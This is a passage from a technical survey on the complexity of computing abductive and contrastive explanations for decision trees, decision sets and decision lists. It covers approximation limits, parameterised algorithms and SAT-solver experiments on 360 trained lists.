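Limiting the number of exceptions avoids the problem with deletion. Fixing another feature only removes examples from consideration, so the number of exceptions can't rise. One pass of deletions therefore finds a minimal explanation with at most δ exceptions, and for trees this takes polynomial time. Finding a smallest such explanation is still NP-hard, because setting δ = 0 gives the exact problem.

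### Trees that split cleanly and models that only go up

Arenas and colleagues identify two cases in which probabilistic explanations are easier. The first concerns trees whose branches have few features in common. A tree's split number is the largest number of features that the subtree rooted at any one node shares with the rest of the tree. For L, the tree that tests y, then z or x, has split number 0, while the tree that tests x first has split number 2 because both of its halves test y and z.

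If the split number is at most a constant c, an algorithm can work upwards from the leaves. For each node, each number of features to fix and each choice among the shared features, it computes the best fraction the subtree allows. There are at most 2^c choices among the shared features, so the algorithm takes polynomial time.

The first tree for L shows how this works for e = (0, 0, 1) when we may fix one feature. The subtree that tests z gives class 0 with fraction 1 if we fix z and 1/2 if we don't. The subtree that tests x gives 0 if we fix x and 1/2 if we don't. At the root there are three ways to use the one feature:

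- Fix y, which leads to the z subtree with z open and gives 1/2.
- Fix z and leave y open, which gives the average of 1 and 1/2, or 3/4.
- Fix x and leave y open, which gives the average of 1/2 and 0, or 1/4.

The best choice is {z}, as in the table.

The second case is monotone models, in which changing a feature from 0 to 1 never changes the class from 1 to 0. For an example in class 1, fixing a feature at 1 can only raise the fraction of completions in class 1, and fixing one at 0 can only lower it. We can therefore release all the features fixed at 0 first, then apply ordinary deletion to those fixed at 1. This finds a minimal explanation, though not necessarily a smallest one, in polynomial time whenever we can count the completions in class 1 efficiently, as we can for trees. The hardness proof for smallest exact explanations uses only monotone trees, but Arenas and colleagues did not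 settle whether the problem is also hard for these trees at lower thresholds.

### An explicit algorithm for few rules

Finding exact explanations is FPT when parameterised by the number of rules, but the proof relies on a circuit theorem that doesn't cover counting completions. Ordyniak, Rychlicki and Szeider replace the theorem with an explicit counting algorithm, which they apply to trees, decision sets and decision lists.

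If a term contradicts a fixed value, no completion satisfies it. Otherwise 2^u completions do, where u is the number of features that are neither fixed nor in the term. For several terms, the algorithm uses inclusion-exclusion, adding the counts for single terms, subtracting those for pairs, adding those for triples and so on. In the decision set for L with z = 1, the term "x = 1 and y = 1" covers one completion and "y = 0 and z = 1" covers two. No completion satisfies both, so 1 + 2 − 0 = 3 of the four completions get class 0.

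In a decision list, the number of examples that a rule decides is the number that satisfy at least one term up to and including that rule's, minus the number that satisfy at least one earlier term. Adding these differences for all rules of a class gives the size of the class. A tree is simpler because no example reaches two leaves. The algorithm adds up the number of examples at each leaf of the rarer class, and subtracts this sum from the total number of examples if it needs the size of the other class.

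This evaluates one choice of features, but there are 2^n choices. To reduce this number, the algorithm assigns two features the same type if every term has the same condition on both. Each of the t terms either requires a feature f to be 1, requires it to be 0 or doesn't mention it, so there are at most 3^t types. Exchanging two features of the same type doesn't affect any count. For a local explanation, the algorithm therefore only needs to consider how many features of each type are fixed at 0 and how many at 1.

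Most of these numbers are also unnecessary. Suppose an explanation fixes some but not all features in each of two groups, G and H. Let g be the contribution to the fraction from terms that involve G but not H, and h the contribution from terms that involve H but not G. If we fix one more feature in G and one fewer in H, g doubles and h halves. The opposite exchange halves g and doubles h. When g and h are not negative, at least one of 2g + h/2 and g/2 + 2h is no smaller than g + h. Repeating the better exchange never lowers the fraction, so we can continue until one of the groups is completely fixed or completely open. At most one group therefore needs to be partly fixed, apart from single features fixed to contradict a term, of which at most t are necessary.

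For local explanations, the running time is proportional to

6^t · 3^(t²) · 4^(3^t) · p · n,

where n is the number of features and p ≤ 2^t is the number of consistent combinations of terms. For t = 2, the factor 4^(3^t) is 4^9 = 262,144. For t = 3, it is 4^27, or about 1.8 × 10^16. For a tree, t is the number of leaves of the rarer class.

The bound assumes that all 3^t types occur. If fewer occur, their number replaces 3^t in the exponent, so the factor for a model with six terms and eight types is 4^8 = 65,536. The method therefore suits models with a few long rules and many interchangeable features. If ten short rules mention 30 features, all of different types, trying all 2^30 subsets is faster.

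#### A gap for decision lists

The exchange step needs g and h not to be negative, and Ordyniak and colleagues apply it without checking this. For trees and decision sets the gap is harmless, because where a contribution is negative, fixing those features doesn't help and a smallest explanation leaves them open. In a decision list it can matter, as the following list shows:

- if a1, a2, a3, b1, b2 and b3 are all 1, then class 1
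- else if c = 1, then class 1
- else if a1, a2 and a3 are all 1, then class 0
- else if b1, b2 and b3 are all 1, then class 0
- else if d = 1 and g = 1, then class 1
- else class 0

In the example where the six a and b features are 1 and the other three are 0, fixing two a features and two b features puts 21 of the 32 completions in class 1. Fixing three of one kind and one of the other gives only 20, and no other set of four or fewer features reaches 21/32. At that threshold, the smallest explanation leaves both the a and b groups partly fixed. A search that allows only one partly fixed group would return five features.

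So the proof doesn't cover probabilistic explanations of decision lists. Finding them may still be FPT in the number of rules, perhaps through integer programming with few variables. Even if it isn't, we can solve the problem in polynomial time for any constant number of rules by trying every possible number of fixed features in each group.

Exact explanations of lists are unaffected. Whether all completions get the same class depends only on whether none, some or all of the features in a group are fixed, so it is enough to try fixing none, one or all of them. This gives an explicit algorithm for lists with few rules that does not use circuits or logic.

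### Settling for a near-smallest explanation

The exact problems of finding anchors, abductive explanations for trees, and abductive explanations for examples in the default class of a decision set all amount to Hitting Set with an explicit list of sets. A greedy algorithm for these problems repeatedly picks the feature that hits the most remaining sets. If k features can hit every set, then at each step one of them hits at least 1/k of the remaining sets, so about k · ln m choices are enough for m sets.

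Suppose a tree has 500 leaves of the other class and the smallest explanation has three features. Each greedy choice rules out at least a third of the remaining leaves, so the algorithm picks at most 15 features. *Near-Logarithmic Inapproximability of Parameterized Set Cover* (Lin and Zheng, 2026) describes a variant that stops choosing greedily when few sets remain and solves the rest exactly. Here, eight greedy choices leave at most 18 leaves. A table with one entry for each of their 2^18 subsets is then used to find the fewest features that rule out those leaves. At most three are needed, for a total of at most 11.

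When the sets are small, another method has a better guarantee. It picks any unhit set, adds all its features to the solution, and repeats until every set is hit. The sets it picks have no features in common, so every solution must contain a different feature from each. If no set has more than d features, the result is therefore at most d times the minimum size. For the default class of a decision set with three conditions per term, the factor is 3.

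In general, the greedy guarantee is almost the best possible in polynomial time. Lin and Zheng recall that approximating Set Cover within a factor of (1 − ε) · ln m is NP-hard for every ε > 0. Set Cover is Hitting Set with the roles of sets and elements exchanged, and the reductions from Hitting Set to explanations preserve the size of every solution, so the limit also applies to abductive explanations of trees.

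For decision sets and lists in general, accepting explanations within some factor of the smallest size does not make the problem tractable, whatever the factor. An algorithm that always found an abductive explanation at most 1,000 times the smallest size would have to return the empty set whenever the empty set is an explanation, so it could recognise tautologies. Contrastive explanations are hard for a different reason, since finding one of any size is already NP-hard when rules have three conditions.

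#### Approximation with the size as parameter

A logarithmic approximation factor is unsatisfying when k is small, because it grows with the model. If three features are enough, a reader might accept an explanation with nine, or even 2^3 · 3 = 24, but not one whose size grows with the number of leaves. This suggests looking for an FPT algorithm that, for some computable function F, finds an explanation with at most F(k) · k features whenever one with k features exists.

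Downey and Fellows listed the corresponding question for Dominating Set among the "most infamous" open problems of parameterised complexity. *On the Parameterized Complexity of Approximating Dominating Set* (Karthik C. S., Laekhanukit and Manurangsi, 2017) answered it by showing that no such algorithm exists for any F unless FPT = W[1]. Under the same assumption, it rules out an approximation factor of (log n)^(1/poly(k)), where poly(k) is a fixed polynomial in k. For fixed k, this factor exceeds F(k) once n is large enough, and smaller inputs can be solved by brute force in FPT time.

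Dominating Set is a special case of Hitting Set, so the same size-preserving reductions transfer the result to abductive explanations for trees and to contrastive explanations for decision lists and decision sets with rules of any length. When the rules are short, the branching search makes approximation unnecessary for contrastive explanations. The argument doesn't cover global explanations of trees, because their hardness proof reduces from Multicoloured Clique.

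Lin and Zheng later proved that it is W[1]-hard to approximate Set Cover within a factor of about log n / (k² · log log n), where n is the number of sets. This narrowed the gap to the greedy algorithm's guarantee, and for fixed k the two are close. Under the weaker assumption FPT ≠ W[2], *Constant Approximating Parameterized k-SetCover is W[2]-hard* (2022) shows that no FPT algorithm can approximate Set Cover within any constant factor.

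None of these results relies on ETH. Assuming ETH, Karthik C. S. and colleagues also proved that approximation within their factor takes more than n^o(k) time. Lin and Zheng rule out f(k) · n^o(k) time for their larger factor, even for randomised algorithms, under a hypothesis about finding k vectors with no coordinate at which all of them are 1.

### Near-smallest explanations with exceptions

Combining the two relaxations might seem the most promising approach, but for trees it gives the worst result. Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, shows that for every ε > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish between two extreme situations:

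- Some set of at most n^ε features guarantees the class with probability at least 1 − ε.
- No set of fewer than n − n^ε features guarantees it with probability even ε.

For example, if n = 10,000 and ε = 1/4, ten features give 75% certainty in the first situation, while in the second even 25% certainty takes at least 9,990. For exact explanations of trees, the greedy algorithm always finds one within a logarithmic factor of the smallest size, so allowing exceptions makes the problem much harder to approximate.

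The proof starts from a version of Hitting Set in which a solution must hit each set exactly once. It is NP-hard to distinguish instances that have such a solution from those in which no choice of elements hits more than half of the sets exactly once. Kozachinskiy builds a tree that picks a set at random and tests its features. The tree outputs class 1 with probability 3/4 if the explanation leaves open an auxiliary feature and exactly one feature of the set, and with probability at most 5/8 otherwise.

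The difference between the two kinds of instance is small when averaged over the whole tree. Chaining together a logarithmic number of independent copies, and requiring a large enough share of them to give class 1, widens the difference so that the average is almost 1 for one kind and almost 0 for the other. The last step adds a second route to class 1, a long conjunction of new features that are all 1 in the example. If the first route fails, an explanation has to fix nearly all of these features.

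The combined tree's size is slightly more than polynomial, so the theorem assumes that SAT has no quasi-polynomial algorithm, meaning one that takes 2^((log n)^c) steps for a constant c. The new SAT algorithms are much slower than that, and the Satisfiability Hypothesis that Brunner and colleagues favour would imply the assumption. The result also covers decision sets and decision lists, because the leaves of a tree can serve as the terms of a set or the rules of a list.

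Small explanations are much easier to find for linear models. Subercaseaux and colleagues allow the threshold to vary slightly, arguing that a bank customer who asks for 95% certainty is unlikely to object to 94.9997%. Their algorithm draws a threshold at random from the interval between γ − ε and γ + ε. It ranks the features by how strongly each supports the decision, then looks for the shortest initial part of the ranking that reaches the threshold, estimating fractions by sampling. Sampling can't distinguish a fraction just above a threshold from one just below it, but a random threshold is unlikely to fall that close to any of the fractions. For fixed ε and failure probability, the running time is nearly linear in the number of features. The same relaxation doesn't help with trees, because Kozachinskiy's two situations differ at every threshold between ε and 1 − ε.

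### Averaging over all examples

The obstacles to deletion and greedy choice disappear if the explanation describes the model's average behaviour instead of one decision. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, call this setting global, but they don't mean the partial assignments of earlier sections. They score a set of features by the probability that a randomly drawn example gets the same class as a second one drawn to agree with it on that set.

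For L, this probability is 1/2 for the empty set, 5/8 for {z}, 3/4 for {x, z} and 1 for all three features. Adding x to {z} lowered the fraction for e = (0, 0, 1) from 3/4 to 1/2, but it raises the average over all examples. In general, if a fraction p of a group of examples has class 1, two random members have the same class with probability p² + (1 − p)². Fixing another feature splits the group in two, and the average over the two parts is never lower than the value for the whole group because this function is convex.

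Deletion therefore finds a minimal set. It takes polynomial time for trees with independent features. If the distribution is a fixed dataset, the same is true for any model that classifies examples quickly, including neural networks.

Bassan and colleagues also obtain approximation guarantees for finding smallest sets. Their contrastive score is the average probability that redrawing the chosen features changes the class. When features are independent, each new feature adds less to this score as the set grows, which allows a greedy algorithm to find a set within a factor of O(ln |D|) of the smallest on a fixed dataset D. The guarantee for sufficient sets is weaker, because there each new feature adds more as the set grows.

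These sets show which features the model relies on overall, but not why the bank refused a particular loan. Bassan and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves any bounded approximation factor for single decisions of neural networks and tree ensembles, even if the dataset contains only one example.

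## Computing explanations with SAT solvers

Checking whether a few features guarantee a decision list's output is coNP-complete, but a SAT solver on an ordinary laptop can do it for lists with thousands of conditions. A SAT solver takes a collection of clauses and either finds an assignment that satisfies them all or proves that none exists. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva used one to find all the minimal explanations of both kinds for every example in 72 datasets, and no list took more than half an hour.

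Most SAT solvers repeatedly choose a value for a variable and work out which other values the clauses then force. When this leads to a contradiction, the solver derives a clause that rules out the choices responsible, and backtracks. This takes exponential time in the worst case, but solvers can solve many large formulas from practical applications quickly.

### From a decision list to clauses

To test a guarantee, we need a formula whose solutions are exactly the examples of the other class. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva write one formula for the whole list, rather than a separate one for each rule of that class, as in the branching search. For every rule of the original class, the formula requires that either the rule does not apply or an earlier rule does. No rule of the original class then decides the example, so a rule of the other class must, because some rule always decides.

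For the list L and the example e = (0, 0, 1), the original class is 0, and the rules of class 0 are r1 and r3. Let t1, t2 and t3 stand for "r1 applies", "r2 applies" and "r3 applies". The formula contains the clauses

- not t1
- not t3, or t1, or t2

together with clauses that define t1, t2 and t3. For example, t1 has to be true exactly when x = 1 and y = 1, which takes three clauses: "not t1, or x", "not t1, or y" and "t1, or not x, or not y". The other two rules also need three each, so the formula has 11 clauses.

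We can simplify the formula by hand here. Rule r2 requires z = 0 and r3 requires z = 1, so r2 never applies when r3 does. This leaves the clauses "not x, or not y" and "y, or not z". Their four solutions are (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0), which are the examples of class 1.

We can now fix features to their values in e by adding the clauses "not x", "not y" and "z". With all three, the formula has no solution, because e has class 0. If we add only "not y" and "z", there is still no solution, so {y, z} guarantees the class. If we add only "not x" and "z", the solver finds (0, 1, 1), so {x, z} does not guarantee the class, and changing y flips it.

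The clauses for the list are hard, meaning every solution must satisfy them, and the clauses for the example's values are soft, meaning we may drop them. A minimal abductive explanation is a minimal set of soft clauses that contradicts the hard ones. A minimal contrastive explanation is a minimal set of soft clauses whose removal makes the rest satisfiable. Once Ignatiev and Marques-Silva had the encoding, they could use existing SAT tools to find both kinds of set.

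A feature with more than two values gets one variable per value, and clauses ensure that exactly one of these variables is true. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva wrote a clause for every pair of values, which takes almost two million clauses for a feature with 2,000 values. They chose this inefficient encoding to test how well the method scales. The clauses for the rules are also repetitive, since each lists all the earlier rules. A more compact encoding with extra variables brought no significant gain in their first tests.

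### Finding one explanation

To find a minimal abductive explanation, we can drop features one at a time, calling the solver once per feature. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) describes this procedure for any model that can be written as constraints and applies it to neural networks.

For decision lists, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva add a preliminary step that looks for every feature whose change alone flips the class. An abductive explanation must contain all of these features, so trying to drop them is pointless. They also tried QuickXPlain, a more sophisticated algorithm, but it was slower on their lists.

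To find a minimal contrastive explanation, we start from any solution of the hard clauses, which is an example of the other class. The features on which it differs from the original example form a contrastive explanation, though usually not a minimal one. We then use the solver to look for a solution that matches the original example on every feature that already agrees and on at least one more. We repeat this step until no such solution exists, at which point the remaining differences are a minimal explanation.

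The explanation this search finds depends on the first example the solver returns. The example (1, 1, 1) in L has class 0. If the solver first returns (0, 0, 0), the search can restore y and z and end with {x}. If it first returns (1, 0, 0), the search can restore neither y nor z while x stays at 1, so it ends with {y, z}.

We can find a smallest contrastive explanation with a MaxSAT solver, which satisfies all the hard clauses and as many soft clauses as possible. Here, this means keeping as many of the example's values as possible, so the answer for (1, 1, 1) is {x}.

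### Finding a smallest abductive explanation

A smallest abductive explanation is a smallest set that hits every contrastive explanation, but there may be too many contrastive explanations to list. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore collect them only as needed:

1. Find a smallest set S of features that hits every contrastive explanation collected so far. At the start there are none, so S is empty.
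2. Ask the SAT solver whether the class can change while the features in S keep their values. If it can't, report S.
3. Otherwise, the solver returns an example of the other class. Add the set of features on which it differs from the original example to the collection, and go back to step 1.

For (1, 1, 1) in L, the search can proceed as follows.

| S | Example of class 1 that agrees on S | Next step |
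|---|---|---|
| { } | (0, 1, 1) | collect {x} |
| {x} | (1, 0, 0) | collect {y, z} |
| {x, y} | none | report {x, y} |

Every abductive explanation must hit all the collected sets, and S is a smallest set that does. So if S guarantees the class, it is a smallest abductive explanation.

The loop always ends because each new set contains no feature of S, so the same S cannot come up again. If the smallest explanation has k features, the number of rounds is at most the number of sets with up to k features. For example, in the decision set with 30 terms on separate pairs of features, the all-ones example has more than a billion minimal contrastive explanations, but its smallest abductive explanations have only two features. Since there are 60 features, the loop needs at most 1 + 60 + 1,770 = 1,831 rounds, one for each set of at most two features.

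The number of rounds can be exponential, and steps 1 and 2 are each hard problems. Ignatiev and colleagues adapted the method from *Propositional Abduction with Implicit Hitting Sets* (2016), where it is used to find a smallest set of hypotheses that explains an observation.

### Listing all explanations

Ignatiev and Marques-Silva continue the loop after its first success. Their procedure resembles MARCO, which lists all the minimal contradictory parts of a formula. Whenever they find an abductive explanation, they forbid later choices of S from containing it. They also reduce each contrastive explanation to a minimal one before adding it to the collection.

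In the example, the next choice after {x, y} is {x, z}, which also guarantees class 0. No other set hits both {x} and {y, z} without containing one of the two reported explanations, so the search stops, having found every minimal explanation of both kinds. If some minimal contrastive explanation C were missing, the features outside C would hit all the collected sets without guaranteeing the class, and the search would have continued.

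A MaxSAT solver always chooses an S with as few features as possible, so the abductive explanations appear in order of size, smallest first.

The same search works if the two kinds of explanation swap roles. A third method lists only contrastive explanations. It finds one, adds a clause that forbids it, and looks for the next.

### Results for 360 trained lists

Ignatiev and Marques-Silva took their 72 datasets from two public collections and from earlier studies of explainability and fairness. They divided each dataset into five parts and trained five lists with the CN2 algorithm from the Orange toolkit, leaving out a different part each time. This gave 360 lists. For each list, they ran all three methods on every example in the full dataset, with a limit of 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory per run.

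| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in a list | 6 | 2,055 |
| Conditions in a list | 6 | 6,754 |
| Variables in the formula | 7 | 15,340 |
| Clauses in the formula | 9 | 3,932,987 |
| Abductive explanations found for a list | 16 | 72,838 |
| Contrastive explanations found for a list | 23 | 248,825 |
| Abductive explanations per example (average for a list) | 1 | 22.7 |
| Contrastive explanations per example (average for a list) | 1 | 20.8 |

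All three methods finished on all 360 lists. On the list with 248,825 contrastive explanations, each method found at least 138 of them per second. The search that aims for abductive explanations performed best overall. Listing contrastive explanations directly was faster on most lists but slower on some, perhaps because the solver has to keep a clause for every explanation it has found.

Contrastive explanations averaged at most 2.8 features on any list, while the average for abductive explanations ranged from 1 to 15.8 features. Contrastive explanations were usually more numerous, and most examples had only one minimal abductive explanation.

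The duality between the two kinds of explanation explains this pattern. If an example has a single minimal abductive explanation with 15 features, its minimal contrastive explanations are the 15 sets that each contain just one of these features, so a suitable change to any one of them flips the class.

Such examples are much easier than the worst case in the theory. We can find the 15 features by changing one feature at a time and classifying the result, and a single solver call then confirms that together they guarantee the class. We don't have to choose between sets of features, so for most examples in these datasets only the check could have been difficult, and the solver completed it quickly.

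### Do trained lists have short rules and small explanations?

The branching search for contrastive explanations takes about a^k steps per target rule. On these lists, the explanation size k was usually small. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva report only the total numbers of rules and conditions, not the term size a. If the list with 2,055 rules is also the one with 6,754 conditions, its rules have 3.3 conditions on average, although some may be much longer.

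Whoever trains a list can also limit the length of its rules. Siala and colleagues, for example, tuned the maximum rule length in Orange when they trained their decision sets.

With three conditions per rule and k = 3, the branching search visits at most 40 nodes per target. Even if all 2,055 rules of the longest list were targets, the search would make at most 82,200 passes through the list. Features with more than two values would increase this number. The search therefore looks practical for lists of this kind, but no published paper appears to have implemented it. Ordyniak and colleagues give pseudocode without experiments, and advise caution in drawing immediate practical conclusions from complexity results. The SAT-based tool is public, so someone could compare the two methods on the same lists.

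The other favourable cases in the theory fit these lists less well. An algorithm that takes time exponential in the number of rules is impractical for a list with hundreds of rules. Trying every set of up to k features is also impractical when abductive explanations have 15 features, and explanations of that length are too long for most readers.

Ignatiev and Marques-Silva considered several recent learning algorithms but left them out of their experiments, partly because the resulting lists had only a couple of rules and a few conditions. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the smallest lists in use, but those are also the easiest to explain.

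### An earlier comparison of lists and sets

In *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2020) used solvers for a different task, training the smallest possible lists. They also compared the explanations from optimal lists and optimal decision sets. Their 71 datasets, each with five splits and three ways of turning numerical features into binary ones, gave 1,065 training problems.

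| Type of model | Explanation size, lists | Explanation size, sets |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect (no errors on the training data) | 7.0 | 3.3 |
| Sparse (accepts some errors for a smaller model) | 2.1 | 3.4 |

The perfect lists were smaller than the perfect sets, with 9.1 literals on average compared with 23.3, but their explanations were longer. Sparse lists were smaller than sparse sets and also had shorter explanations. They had about 2.4 literals in the whole model and classified 69.9% of the test examples correctly. The averages for sparse models cover only the problems each program could solve, so they don't all refer to the same datasets.

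These sizes are not sizes of abductive explanations. For a set, Yu and colleagues normally count the literals of a rule that applies. For a list, they count all the conditions up to and including the deciding rule, plus one for the class. This can exaggerate the size considerably, as their own example shows:

- if A = 1, then class 1
- else if B = 1, then class 0
- else if C = 1, then class 1
- else class 0

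An example with A = 0, B = 0 and C = 1 reaches the third rule, so its explanation has size four by their count. But its abductive explanation has only two features, because B = 0 and C = 1 guarantee class 1 whether A is 0 or 1. The comparison therefore shows how much of a list someone has to read to follow a decision, and the figures for perfect lists might be considerably lower with abductive explanations.

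### Trees, forests and a query language

Solvers are also useful for decision trees, where it is easy to check whether a set of features guarantees the prediction but hard to find a smallest such set. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) describes how to find a tree's smallest abductive explanations with a MaxSAT solver. A tree can have exponentially many of these, but the number of minimal contrastive explanations is at most linear in the tree's size. Trained trees may also use far fewer features than the data contain. The tree learned from one dataset with 5,000 features used only 111.

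*EXPLAINER* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) aims to handle many kinds of explanation with one system. It defines a language in which users state what kind of explanation they want. In a related language, they can define what counts as a better explanation, for example by ignoring gender in the comparison.

The number of solver calls for any fixed query in EXPLAINER doesn't depend on the size of the model, provided that we can check in polynomial time whether given feature values force either class. To verify that a proposed abductive explanation of a tree is a smallest one, we first check directly that its feature values force the predicted class, then use a single call to determine whether a smaller explanation exists. Finding a smallest explanation can take more calls, but still only polynomially many.

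Decision trees meet this requirement, and so do decision lists with at most two conditions per rule. Lists with three conditions per rule don't, unless P = NP. For decision sets, we can easily check whether feature values force the default class, but not whether they force the other class. The first check is enough for queries about the smallest change that flips a decision.

The work on EXPLAINER is theoretical. *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* (2023), an earlier version limited to trees, came with a partial implementation that answered queries in seconds on trees with thousands of nodes.

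Random forests seem more difficult. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) computes explanations for trees and forests with answer set programming, a form of logic programming whose solvers work much like SAT solvers. For forests, it averages the number and length of explanations only over the runs that finished. It also mentions that earlier SAT-based work on forests had trouble listing all explanations. The complete success on 360 decision lists may therefore not carry over to ensembles.

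### Why fast solvers do not contradict hardness

A hardness proof shows that some lists are difficult to explain, assuming P ≠ NP, but those lists may not resemble the ones people train. The number of variables is also a poor guide to difficulty, since a standard SAT solver can fail on a decision set much smaller than the largest lists in these experiments.

The construction uses n holes and n + 1 pigeons, with a feature for each pigeon and hole that is 1 if the pigeon is in the hole. For each pigeon, there is a term that applies if it is in no hole. For each hole and each pair of pigeons, there is a term that applies if both are in that hole. All terms predict class 1, and the default class is 0. Since n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole, some term always applies, so every example gets class 1 and the smallest abductive explanation is the empty set.

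To confirm this, a solver has to prove that no example avoids all the terms. Standard SAT solvers reason by resolution, and Armin Haken showed in 1985 that every resolution proof of this fact has a length exponential in n. People can see the answer immediately by counting pigeons and holes, but a solver that only combines clauses can't use that argument. For n = 20, the decision set has 420 features and 4,221 terms, most with only two conditions.

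A learning algorithm is unlikely to produce this decision set, because it chooses rules that fit data. But someone who wanted to make a model's decisions hard to explain could include such a set in a longer list. A solver's success on 360 lists also doesn't guarantee that it will finish on the next one, even if nobody designed that list to be hard. If the solver runs out of time while dropping features, it can still return the remaining features, which guarantee the decision, though some may be superfluous.
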